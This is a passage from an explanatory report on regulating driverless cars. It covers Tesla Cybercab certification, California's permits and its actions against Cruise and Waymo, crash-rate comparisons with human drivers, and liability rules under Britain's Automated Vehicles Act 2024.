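The brake standard is the most awkward for Tesla because it requires a foot control. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that NHTSA had said publicly that a vehicle without a foot-operated brake could not be certified to that standard. Tesla could reasonably argue that the requirement makes no sense in a car without a driver. NHTSA is rewriting several such rules for driverless cars, but the old ones remain in force until it finishes. The agency also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them.

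Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. Only a 30-page guide for emergency crews was public, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. At that point NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab broke any standard.

Tesla could have applied for an exemption instead. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, did so for its own car without a steering wheel and received permission in summer 2026. An exemption works much more like a deployment stage, because the company must argue that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and it can then sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Self-certification has no such limit.

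Neither route tests how well the software drives. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none sets a driving test for an automated system. Even if the audit fully clears the Cybercab, it will not show that the car can recognise a pedestrian in fog.

### Who operates a Cybercab that someone else owns?

In February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a US Senate committee that the company would accept responsibility for any "software error" that caused an incident, just as a driver is liable for a mistake. SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics* quotes the exchange. This promise is easy to make for a taxi that Tesla owns and runs, because there is no driver who could be held responsible instead.

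Much depends on what counts as an error. McGee's car detected the parked Tahoe and did not brake, yet Tesla maintained that the system had worked as designed. Tesla could make the same defence if a driverless car hit something outside its design limits. A human driver could not escape liability for hitting a visible parked car by explaining that they had only learned to stop for moving ones, so Moravy's own comparison implies a broader duty than "software error" suggests.

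On 13 November 2026, Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, with the first deliveries due in Austin in December. The car will not run without a $299 monthly subscription. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached* (2026) and *Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US* (2026) set out the terms, which divide the work very differently from how Autopilot did in 2019.

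| Task | Model S with Autopilot, 2019 | Privately owned Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where the automation may run | Driver, with advice in the manual | Tesla, which can change the area |
| Watching the road | Driver | Tesla's software |
| Arranging scheduled maintenance | Owner | Tesla, under the subscription |
| Penalty for repeated misuse | No Autosteer for the rest of the drive | Car suspended for a week |
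| Insurance | Owner | Owner |

The owner can move the car with the touchscreen, but only for short distances, at up to about 2 mph, and not on public roads. Tesla can also disable the car in bad weather or during an investigation, according to Autotypos' *Cybercab*, and owners need Tesla's written permission to resell. In practice, Tesla is the operating organisation as well as the designer, and the owner is closer to a passenger, despite having bought the car.

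Yet the owner still has to insure the car. Autotypos calls insurance one of the least clear parts of the agreement, because the owner must buy the cover but cannot influence how the car drives. It would be fair to hold owners responsible for what they control, such as tampering with the car or using it for forbidden commercial work. Making them pay for its driving would hold them liable as drivers for something they cannot control. Britain has dealt with this by giving users of approved self-driving cars immunity for how the cars drive.

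In contrast, a 2017 law in Texas, where the first private Cybercabs are due, treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. When Tesla owned both the car and its software, it was clearly the operator. A private buyer will own the car but only subscribe to the software, so a court may have to decide whether the buyer or Tesla owns the "system".

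## Driverless taxis in California: permits granted and withdrawn

California partly makes up for the lack of a federal driving test with permits, which it grants in steps and can withdraw. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026 it barred driverless cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, from the state's freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

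### Two agencies, several permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the road. It issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for *deployment*, which means use outside a test programme. To carry passengers, a taxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which grants it in stages. In one pilot stage, the CPUC let Waymo carry passengers without a driver but did not let it charge them.

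The dates below come from California DMV (2021), Insurance Journal's *California Allows Cruise, Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2022) and CPUC (2023).

| Permission | Agency | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | 2015 | 2014 |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | October 2020 | October 2018 |
| Deployment | DMV | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC | February 2022 | February 2022 |
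| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour | CPUC | August 2023 | August 2023 |

The permits also set the conditions under which the cars could operate. In 2021 the DMV let Cruise run a commercial service only on surface streets in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and in weather no worse than light rain or fog. Waymo's permit covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. That was fast enough for many freeways, but Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until four years later.

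Driving at night and at low speed reduces the harm a faulty car can do, but people also learn less about the fault. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority told the CPUC that driverless cars were stopping in traffic lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. It believed most cases went unreported because they happened late at night, when few people were on the streets to notice.

The CPUC nevertheless approved paid rides at any hour that August. One commissioner, John Reynolds, said he believed in the technology's potential but conceded that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs against the standard" of human drivers.

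### What 50,000 miles can show

Until 2026, a company didn't have to drive a set distance before moving from one permit to the next. The California DMV's new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before an ordinary car can be deployed as a driverless taxi. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven later changes that need new approval, including a new type of road, a new area, longer hours and a speed increase of more than 15 mph. Each application normally requires another 25,000 miles of testing.

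These distances are too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about 60 per million miles. Human drivers on city streets have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so a car could pass this test with a crash rate many times higher than theirs. Driving these distances is more useful for exposing common faults, such as regularly stopping in the middle of a junction.

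The rest of the evidence must come from a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe, backed by evidence about its hardware, software and operation. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it, and must then be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules don't define this term. The decision is therefore largely a matter of judgement, as it was with Early ETOPS for the Boeing 777.

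### What Cruise told the regulator

Days after the CPUC's decision in August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It had used this power in 2021 against Pony.ai, another developer, after small rounding errors shut down a test car's driving system and the car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds. With Cruise, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

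On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a crash, but the car had no way of detecting that a person was underneath it.

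Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and that nobody in the meeting mentioned the dragging.

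Even on the account most favourable to Cruise, the company knew that its car had dragged the pedestrian and left officials to spot this for themselves. A human driver had caused the first impact, so Cruise had a reasonable defence for that part of the crash. But the dragging was a failure of Cruise's software, and the DMV needed to know about it to decide whether the cars should stay on the road. Staged deployment depends on companies reporting such failures, because they hold nearly all the evidence about their own cars.

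The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. The fines that followed were small for a company of its size:

- $112,500 to the CPUC, for withholding information about the crash
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
- a $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

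After losing its permits, Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition. It kept the technology for driver assistance in its ordinary cars.

### The power to restrict part of a service

The April 2026 rules gave the DMV intermediate options between a voluntary deal and a complete shutdown. It can now cut the number of cars, remove an area or type of road from the permit, limit the hours or weather conditions in which the cars operate, or require a human in the car. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". A company that objects has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

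To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem. Once satisfied, the DMV must lift it.

A regulator is more likely to impose a penalty that is proportionate to the fault. Suspending Cruise's whole permit in August 2023 would have been hard to justify over blocked streets, so the DMV had to rely on Cruise's cooperation. The FAA has long had a milder option than suspension, because it can shorten an airline's ETOPS limit, the maximum flying time allowed from a diversion airport.

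### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, starting with selected riders (Jacobs, *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*). Freeways have few pedestrians and no junctions, but cars travel faster there and have fewer safe places to stop.

From early April 2026, Waymo cars in California and Arizona drove past ramp closure signs and into lanes where construction was planned or under way. In one case in May, a car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a work zone and police chased it. Slade told CBS News that the car had sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

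Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reported 13 incidents behind the recall, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The company changed how the software recognises work zones and chooses routes, and tested the changes in simulation and on the road. Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days. Waymo added freeways in Austin in September.

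The changes did not solve the problem. Waymo's later filing with NHTSA lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, slowing all the lanes together, and it briefly moved onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo kept its freeway service open, and three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

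On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, for both taxi rides and testing. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. The decision became public six days later. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in every other market and continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo has in effect returned to the first stage on freeways, but it still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

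Waymo stresses that none of the recent closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. That counts in its favour, but eleven harmless incidents show only that fewer than about one in four such incursions would hurt somebody. Road workers on foot rely on drivers to respect the closure, and the DMV didn't need to wait until one of them was hit before acting.

The restriction has no end date and will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not finished the permanent fix when it filed. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer blocked. Waymo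 had already completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

California's rules also allow the DMV to suspend any car under an open federal recall of its driving system, so the DMV could argue for taking the whole fleet off the road. The Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, has demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence. The evidence seems to support the narrower restriction better, because the closed-lane problem is on freeways and Waymo's record on city streets is good.

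### School buses and software fixes

American drivers must stop when a school bus displays flashing red lights and a stop arm, because children may be crossing. By November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped bus. In one case, a student was still in the road. Waymo updated its software that month and filed a recall in December covering about 3,000 cars. The cars stayed in service, because a software recall can be done remotely.

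The district said at least five of the violations happened after Waymo's update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations that prompted the inquiry happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Waymo maintained in 2025 that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. That could be true, since people also pass stopped buses, but it does not show whether the update fixed the fault.

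Both the freeway and school-bus recalls relied on a prediction that a software change would work. Regulators made similar predictions about aircraft engines, but a mechanic can often trace an engine failure to one worn part. A work zone can be marked by many combinations of cones, signs, parked lorries and police officers, and engineers can test only the combinations they think of.

A better test before driverless cars use freeways would count how many road closures they handle correctly with a safety driver aboard. To show with 95% confidence that the cars make fewer than one mistake per thousand closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an error. That is demanding, but with a fleet of thousands, Waymo could send some cars past known roadworks every night. The result would still apply only to the kinds of closure the cars had encountered.

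### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most useful outside check. It is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund.

Comparing the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers is difficult because robotaxi companies have had to report almost any contact, including a scraped bumper, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers have added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% definitely or possibly met that standard.

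A later comparison covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeway miles from both.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% confidence range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |

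Waymo's rate for all crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, it was slightly higher.

These differences are large, and studies using other methods point the same way. The injury figure probably exaggerates how much better the software drives, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. The researchers also couldn't adjust for the time of day or the speed limit. Their analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied its own mileage data. Its rivals, including Cruise, published too little mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates.

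The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 at their usual rate. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

Raw crash totals are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. But Waymo also does most of the state's driverless driving. In Los Angeles, its crashes tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that crashes per million miles were falling.

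### From a hundred test cars to a fleet

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 cars would need more than 12 years to drive 275 million miles without a death. At the same pace, 4,488 cars would need about 100 days.

Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. It had added about 77 million of them in the previous nine months, or roughly two million a week. The service has grown considerably since, so its total has almost certainly passed 275 million.

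Waymo has not necessarily passed the test, which allowed no deaths. By June 2026, companies had reported two deaths to NHTSA in crashes involving automated cars, regardless of who was at fault. If both counted against Waymo, it would need to drive about 578 million miles to show with the same confidence that its death rate was no higher than the national average.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all American roads. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show that its cars did no worse, a company would need about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, or 286 million with two. Waymo could therefore meet a fair test for city streets well before it met the national one. Either total would still include miles driven by many versions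 of the software.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled hundreds of possible futures in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. Slightly safer cars prevent some deaths straight away, and designers can learn from their use and improve them sooner.

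Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, made a similar complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He argued that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

The crash figures partly support this argument. Robotaxis do drive extra miles without passengers. In California, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them, so they drove about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. At the crash rates in Teoh and colleagues' study, replacing a million miles of private driving with Waymo rides would still reduce police-reportable crashes by about 40% and injury crashes by about 64%. The reduction would be smaller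 if cheap rides led people to travel more or replaced bus journeys.

Critics of this approach question whether being safer than a human is enough. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate does not make a driverless service "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober drivers instead. A lower average crash rate can also hide a new danger to a particular group. The state would not excuse a human driver who repeatedly drove into closed work zones just because they had fewer crashes than other drivers.

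Both sides have a point, but neither should apply the city figures to freeways, because driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways during the study. The study therefore cannot show that the November ban causes deaths. The ban may do some harm by sending passengers back to human-driven cars or onto slower routes, but nobody has published the evidence needed to measure that harm. The evidence is much better for city streets, where a long suspension would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

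Kalra and Groves's argument also depends on early failures not setting the technology back. Cruise's collapse is a warning that a company which expands quickly and then loses public trust may delay the benefits it was hurrying to provide.

### Remote staff and who answers for them

A driverless taxi can still get help from people elsewhere. California distinguishes a *remote driver*, who can control the car, from a *remote assistant*, who gives it information or instructions while the software continues to drive. Waymo uses remote assistants. For example, if the software can't determine which lane is open, the car can send images to an assistant and request guidance.

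This avoids part of the problem that Bainbridge described, since the assistant doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours. But the assistant joins in the middle of a difficult situation, sees it only through the car's sensors, and may have seconds to understand a scene that a driver in the car would have been watching for minutes.

Many cars may also need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed and Waymo cars stopped in the road. A support team large enough for an ordinary evening may be much too small when one cause affects hundreds of cars, just as having three speed sensors doesn't protect an airliner if all three ice up together.

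The 2026 rules require remote staff to have suitable licences and training. They must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car, move it as directed or let a responder move it. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police can now send a *notice of noncompliance* to the company, since there is no driver to ticket. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that the important thing is what happens afterwards. A pattern of notices could give the DMV grounds to restrict a permit. Cruise's history suggests that companies have more reason to fear this than any other penalty.

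The company must answer to the DMV for its remote staff, even if another firm employs them. The DMV can refuse a permit if something a contractor did or failed to do makes the cars unreasonably dangerous. The company must also prove it can pay damages for crashes its cars cause.

Responsibility is clearer here than it was in Tempe, where Uber's safety driver was the only person prosecutors charged. Waymo designs the driving system and runs the service, so it can't blame a driver or a separate designer or operator. But a remote assistant who wrongly tells a car that a lane is open could still end up in the moral crumple zone. The permit rules make the company answerable to its regulator, but they don't determine whether a prosecutor could charge the assistant.

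## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: moving responsibility from driver to company

California's permit rules leave open whom prosecutors can charge when a driverless car hurts someone. Britain has tried to settle this in advance. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat stops being responsible for the driving when an approved system takes over, and a company becomes responsible instead. The Act became law in May 2024, but nobody has this protection yet because the government cannot approve a car until Parliament agrees a statement of safety principles, which ministers plan to present in 2027.

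The Act follows a January 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They recommended a clear line between features that only assist a driver and features that drive, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). To qualify as self-driving, a car would have to be safe even if no human was watching the road, as Mondaq's *Law Commissions recommend further legislation* reports. A company therefore can't win approval for a self-driving system and then blame the customer for failing to watch it. Tesla's Autopilot would count as driver assistance, so its driver would remain responsible.

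### An entity, a user and an operator

The Act creates three roles:

- The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company that answers for how the car drives. It must be reputable and financially sound, and it must make sure that the car still meets the test it passed when the government approved it.
- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take control while the system drives. They may stop watching the road, but they must respond to a request to take over.
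- The *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* oversees journeys on which nobody in the car needs to be able to drive. It must detect problems during the journey and respond to them.

Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* likens a system with a user-in-charge to SAE Level 3, and a system without one to Levels 4 and 5. One company could be both the self-driving entity and the operator, or a taxi firm could operate cars that another company designed.

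The Secretary of State for Transport approves each vehicle or type of vehicle, whereas American carmakers certify their own. Each approval must specify the locations and circumstances in which the system may drive, which gives the operating envelope legal force. The government could approve a car for motorways first and add other roads later. It can also narrow or suspend an approval after a single traffic offence, or do so temporarily while it investigates a suspected problem.

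### How safe is a careful and competent driver?

A car passes the *self-driving test* if its designer intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A car travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no human is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the statement of safety principles must spell out, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

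The Law Commissions considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted disagreed, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The Act requires principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

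In June 2026 the government proposed no more than that minimum in *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on ten draft principles. The minimum is still higher than the average for human drivers, which Teoh and colleagues considered a poor test of safety. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

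Participants in the department's workshops pointed out that the phrase is still vague. British courts use a similar phrase to judge careless driving, but they apply it to one person's conduct after the event. A regulator has to decide beforehand whether software will meet the standard in situations that nobody has listed.

The department's solution is to examine a car's behaviour, such as how it anticipates hazards or responds to the emergency services. Government driving-test specialists have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess learners. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for one type of system: a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

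These tests are practical, but they assume that a car which drives well in front of an examiner will drive well elsewhere. This is reasonable for people, who bring common sense to situations the test did not include, but software can fail in ways that no licensed driver would. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian along a street might have passed many such tests.

The department rejected a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. London's first trial has up to 15 cars. If each drove 100 miles a day for a year, together they would cover about 550,000 miles, one five-hundredth of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The department's argument will weaken as fleets grow, and the Act already requires an annual report on how well approved cars are performing.

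techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from a technology trade body, supports the standard and the focus on behaviour but asks for more guidance. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, give their law firm's view that some of the wording is too weak. A duty to "be considerate around" cyclists and children, for example, seems to demand less than careful and competent driving.

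### What the user must still do

While the system drives, the user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the car is driving, from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving. The law still treats the user as the driver for other purposes, so they must be insured, make sure the load is safe and be fit to drive. They can lose their immunity if they:

- fail to take over before the time allowed runs out
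- get out and leave the car stopped somewhere illegal
- enter a toll road without paying
- tamper with the car so that the system runs outside its approved conditions.

The Act also creates an offence of switching the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

A takeover request must be noticeable to anyone who might legally be the user, including disabled people. It must allow enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally during that time. If the user doesn't respond, the car must alert them again when that time runs out and then deal safely with the situation, for example by stopping.

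### One crash under three sets of facts

Suppose that a car on a dual carriageway hits a stationary van and seriously injures the van's driver, who is standing beside it.

If the system was driving and had not asked for a takeover, prosecutors cannot convict the user of careless or dangerous driving. The Act creates no equivalent offence for the company, known as the self-driving entity. Instead, if the car did something that would have been an offence by a human driver, the regulator can order the company to correct the fault, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can suspend the car's approval. The company faces prosecution under the Act only if it concealed safety information, although the general criminal law still applies. The car's insurer compensates victims. Under a 2018 law, they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault if the car was driving itself, as SCL's *Law Commissions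 publish results of automated vehicles project* explains. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

If the car had asked the user to take over and the time ran out while they were watching a film, prosecutors could charge the user as they would a driver who sat behind the wheel and did nothing. But the user keeps their immunity if the crash happened because the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover. The user could argue that a properly designed car would have stopped before it reached the van. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The regulator could penalise the company for the same failure, or for a request that gave too little time or was too easy to miss. The insurer still pays the van driver, but if the system had already switched off, the van driver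 might have to show that the user was negligent.

If the car was a driverless taxi, its passengers have no responsibility for the driving. The regulator can act against the self-driving entity, the operator or both. But if the operator's staff breached the licence by ignoring the car's report of a failed sensor, and that breach was the whole cause, the regulator must pursue the operator and cannot penalise the self-driving entity for the car's offence. Anyone who ran the taxi without an approved system or a licensed operator could go to prison for up to five years for causing the injury, or for life if the van driver died. The insurer pays as before. The Act gives special immunity only to a person inside the vehicle, so a remote assistant who gave the car bad advice would face the same risk of blame as Waymo's assistants in California.

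### Taking over after an hour of not watching

The takeover request brings back the problem Bainbridge described. A user may legally ignore the road for an hour and then have to understand a difficult situation in seconds. The Act reduces this danger by requiring the car to keep driving during the handover and to cope if nobody responds. In aviation terms, the car has to be closer to fail-operational than to fail-passive.

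The law is harder on users who do respond to a request to take control. Once they take over, they are responsible for their own driving. They remain protected from the results of what the car did earlier only if they then drive to the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A generous court would count the hour of permitted inattention among those circumstances, but a strict court might not, and could then convict someone who took over promptly and steered badly. A user who ignored the request would keep their immunity because the car had failed to stop safely.

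Much therefore depends on how long users get to take back control. The government has raised the idea of a minimum interval, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, but it has not set one. The draft safety principles leave the handover to other rules.

Users who claim immunity must prove that the system was driving and that the takeover period had not ended. The best proof will be in the car's records, which the company may control, and the company may benefit if the records indicate that the user was responsible. The Act allows rules about sharing data with authorities and businesses such as insurers. Those rules also need to give accused users access.

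### Prison for concealing a danger

The Act's harshest penalties are for dishonesty about safety. A self-driving entity or operator commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it must provide. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

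A company cannot go to prison, so the Act extends the offence to individuals. A senior manager who agrees to the concealment is also guilty. The government can also require a company to nominate someone, with their consent, as responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, that person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. Nominating someone in advance makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, which was the defence lawyers offered for the one Boeing employee who stood trial. But if companies nominate a junior compliance officer, they could create a new moral crumple zone, so the rules should require someone with real authority.

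The Act treats bad driving by software mainly as a matter for regulators, and lying about it as a crime. A software fault rarely comes from one person's recklessness, and companies may report faults more openly if an honest report does not lead to prosecution. For the same reason, the Act provides for specialist inspectors who, like BEA in France, look for causes without assigning blame. Some victims may still feel that a penalty notice is too little when a human driver might have gone to prison.

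### Words that advertisers may not use

From 7 January 2027, businesses may not use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to promote a vehicle that the government has not approved as automated. Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) lists eight such terms and says the penalties are fines and up to two years in prison. Tesla apparently could not market its supervised system in Britain as "Full Self-Driving". "Autopilot" is not on the list, but using it could fall under the Act's wider offence of promoting a product in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself. The judge in the Benavides case thought the name potentially confusing.

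### What is in force in December 2026

The government planned driverless pilots for 2026 and the full system for 2027. The minister's statement to Parliament, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), gives the timetable for the safety principles. techUK expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year.

| Part of the system | Position in early December 2026 |
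|---|---|
| Permits for automated passenger services | Available since 15 May 2026 |
| Restricted marketing terms | Take effect on 7 January 2027 |
| Statement of safety principles | Consultation over; due before Parliament in 2027 |
| Approval of cars, and so immunity for users | Cannot begin until the statement takes effect |
| Detailed rules on takeovers and operators | Further consultation still to come |

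A 2027 launch leaves little room for delay, because both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement and the government still has to write the detailed rules.

The pilots are also behind the legal timetable. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that they used ordinary private hire licences instead of the new permits. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. The trial therefore tests Wayve's software but not the Act's transfer of responsibility. When it began, nobody had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. In August, Waymo still planned to offer rides without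 a driver there by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*.

A company that wants a permit for a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The authority has six weeks to reply and must give written reasons if it refuses. Otherwise, the law assumes that it agrees. This gives London far more say than San Francisco had over Cruise. Local agencies in California have very limited authority (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*).

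### Germany, Slovakia and a UN regulation

A 2021 German law allows driverless cars in approved areas under a *technical supervisor*, who must be a human being and can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre the car proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly, because the car must be able to reach a safe state by itself. Britain gives the comparable duty to a licensed company, which makes it harder to blame one employee for a badly staffed control room.

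Slovakia's law, in force since 1 December 2026, also relies on a human supervisor, who may watch several cars but drive only one at a time. In Refresher's *Taxík bez šoféra už čoskoro aj na slovenských cestách*, the transport analyst Jozef Drahovský says that AI has no legal personality, so criminal and traffic liability always stays with a human. The British Act shows that liability can instead fall on a company, which is also a legal person.

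A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would make technical approval more similar across countries. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case and continued monitoring of cars in use, and the cars would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport said in June 2026 that, if adopted, the regulation should come into force in early 2027. It would not settle who is to blame for a crash, so two countries could approve the same car on the same evidence but prosecute different people if it hit someone.

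## AI prescribing in Utah: physician review that loosens in steps

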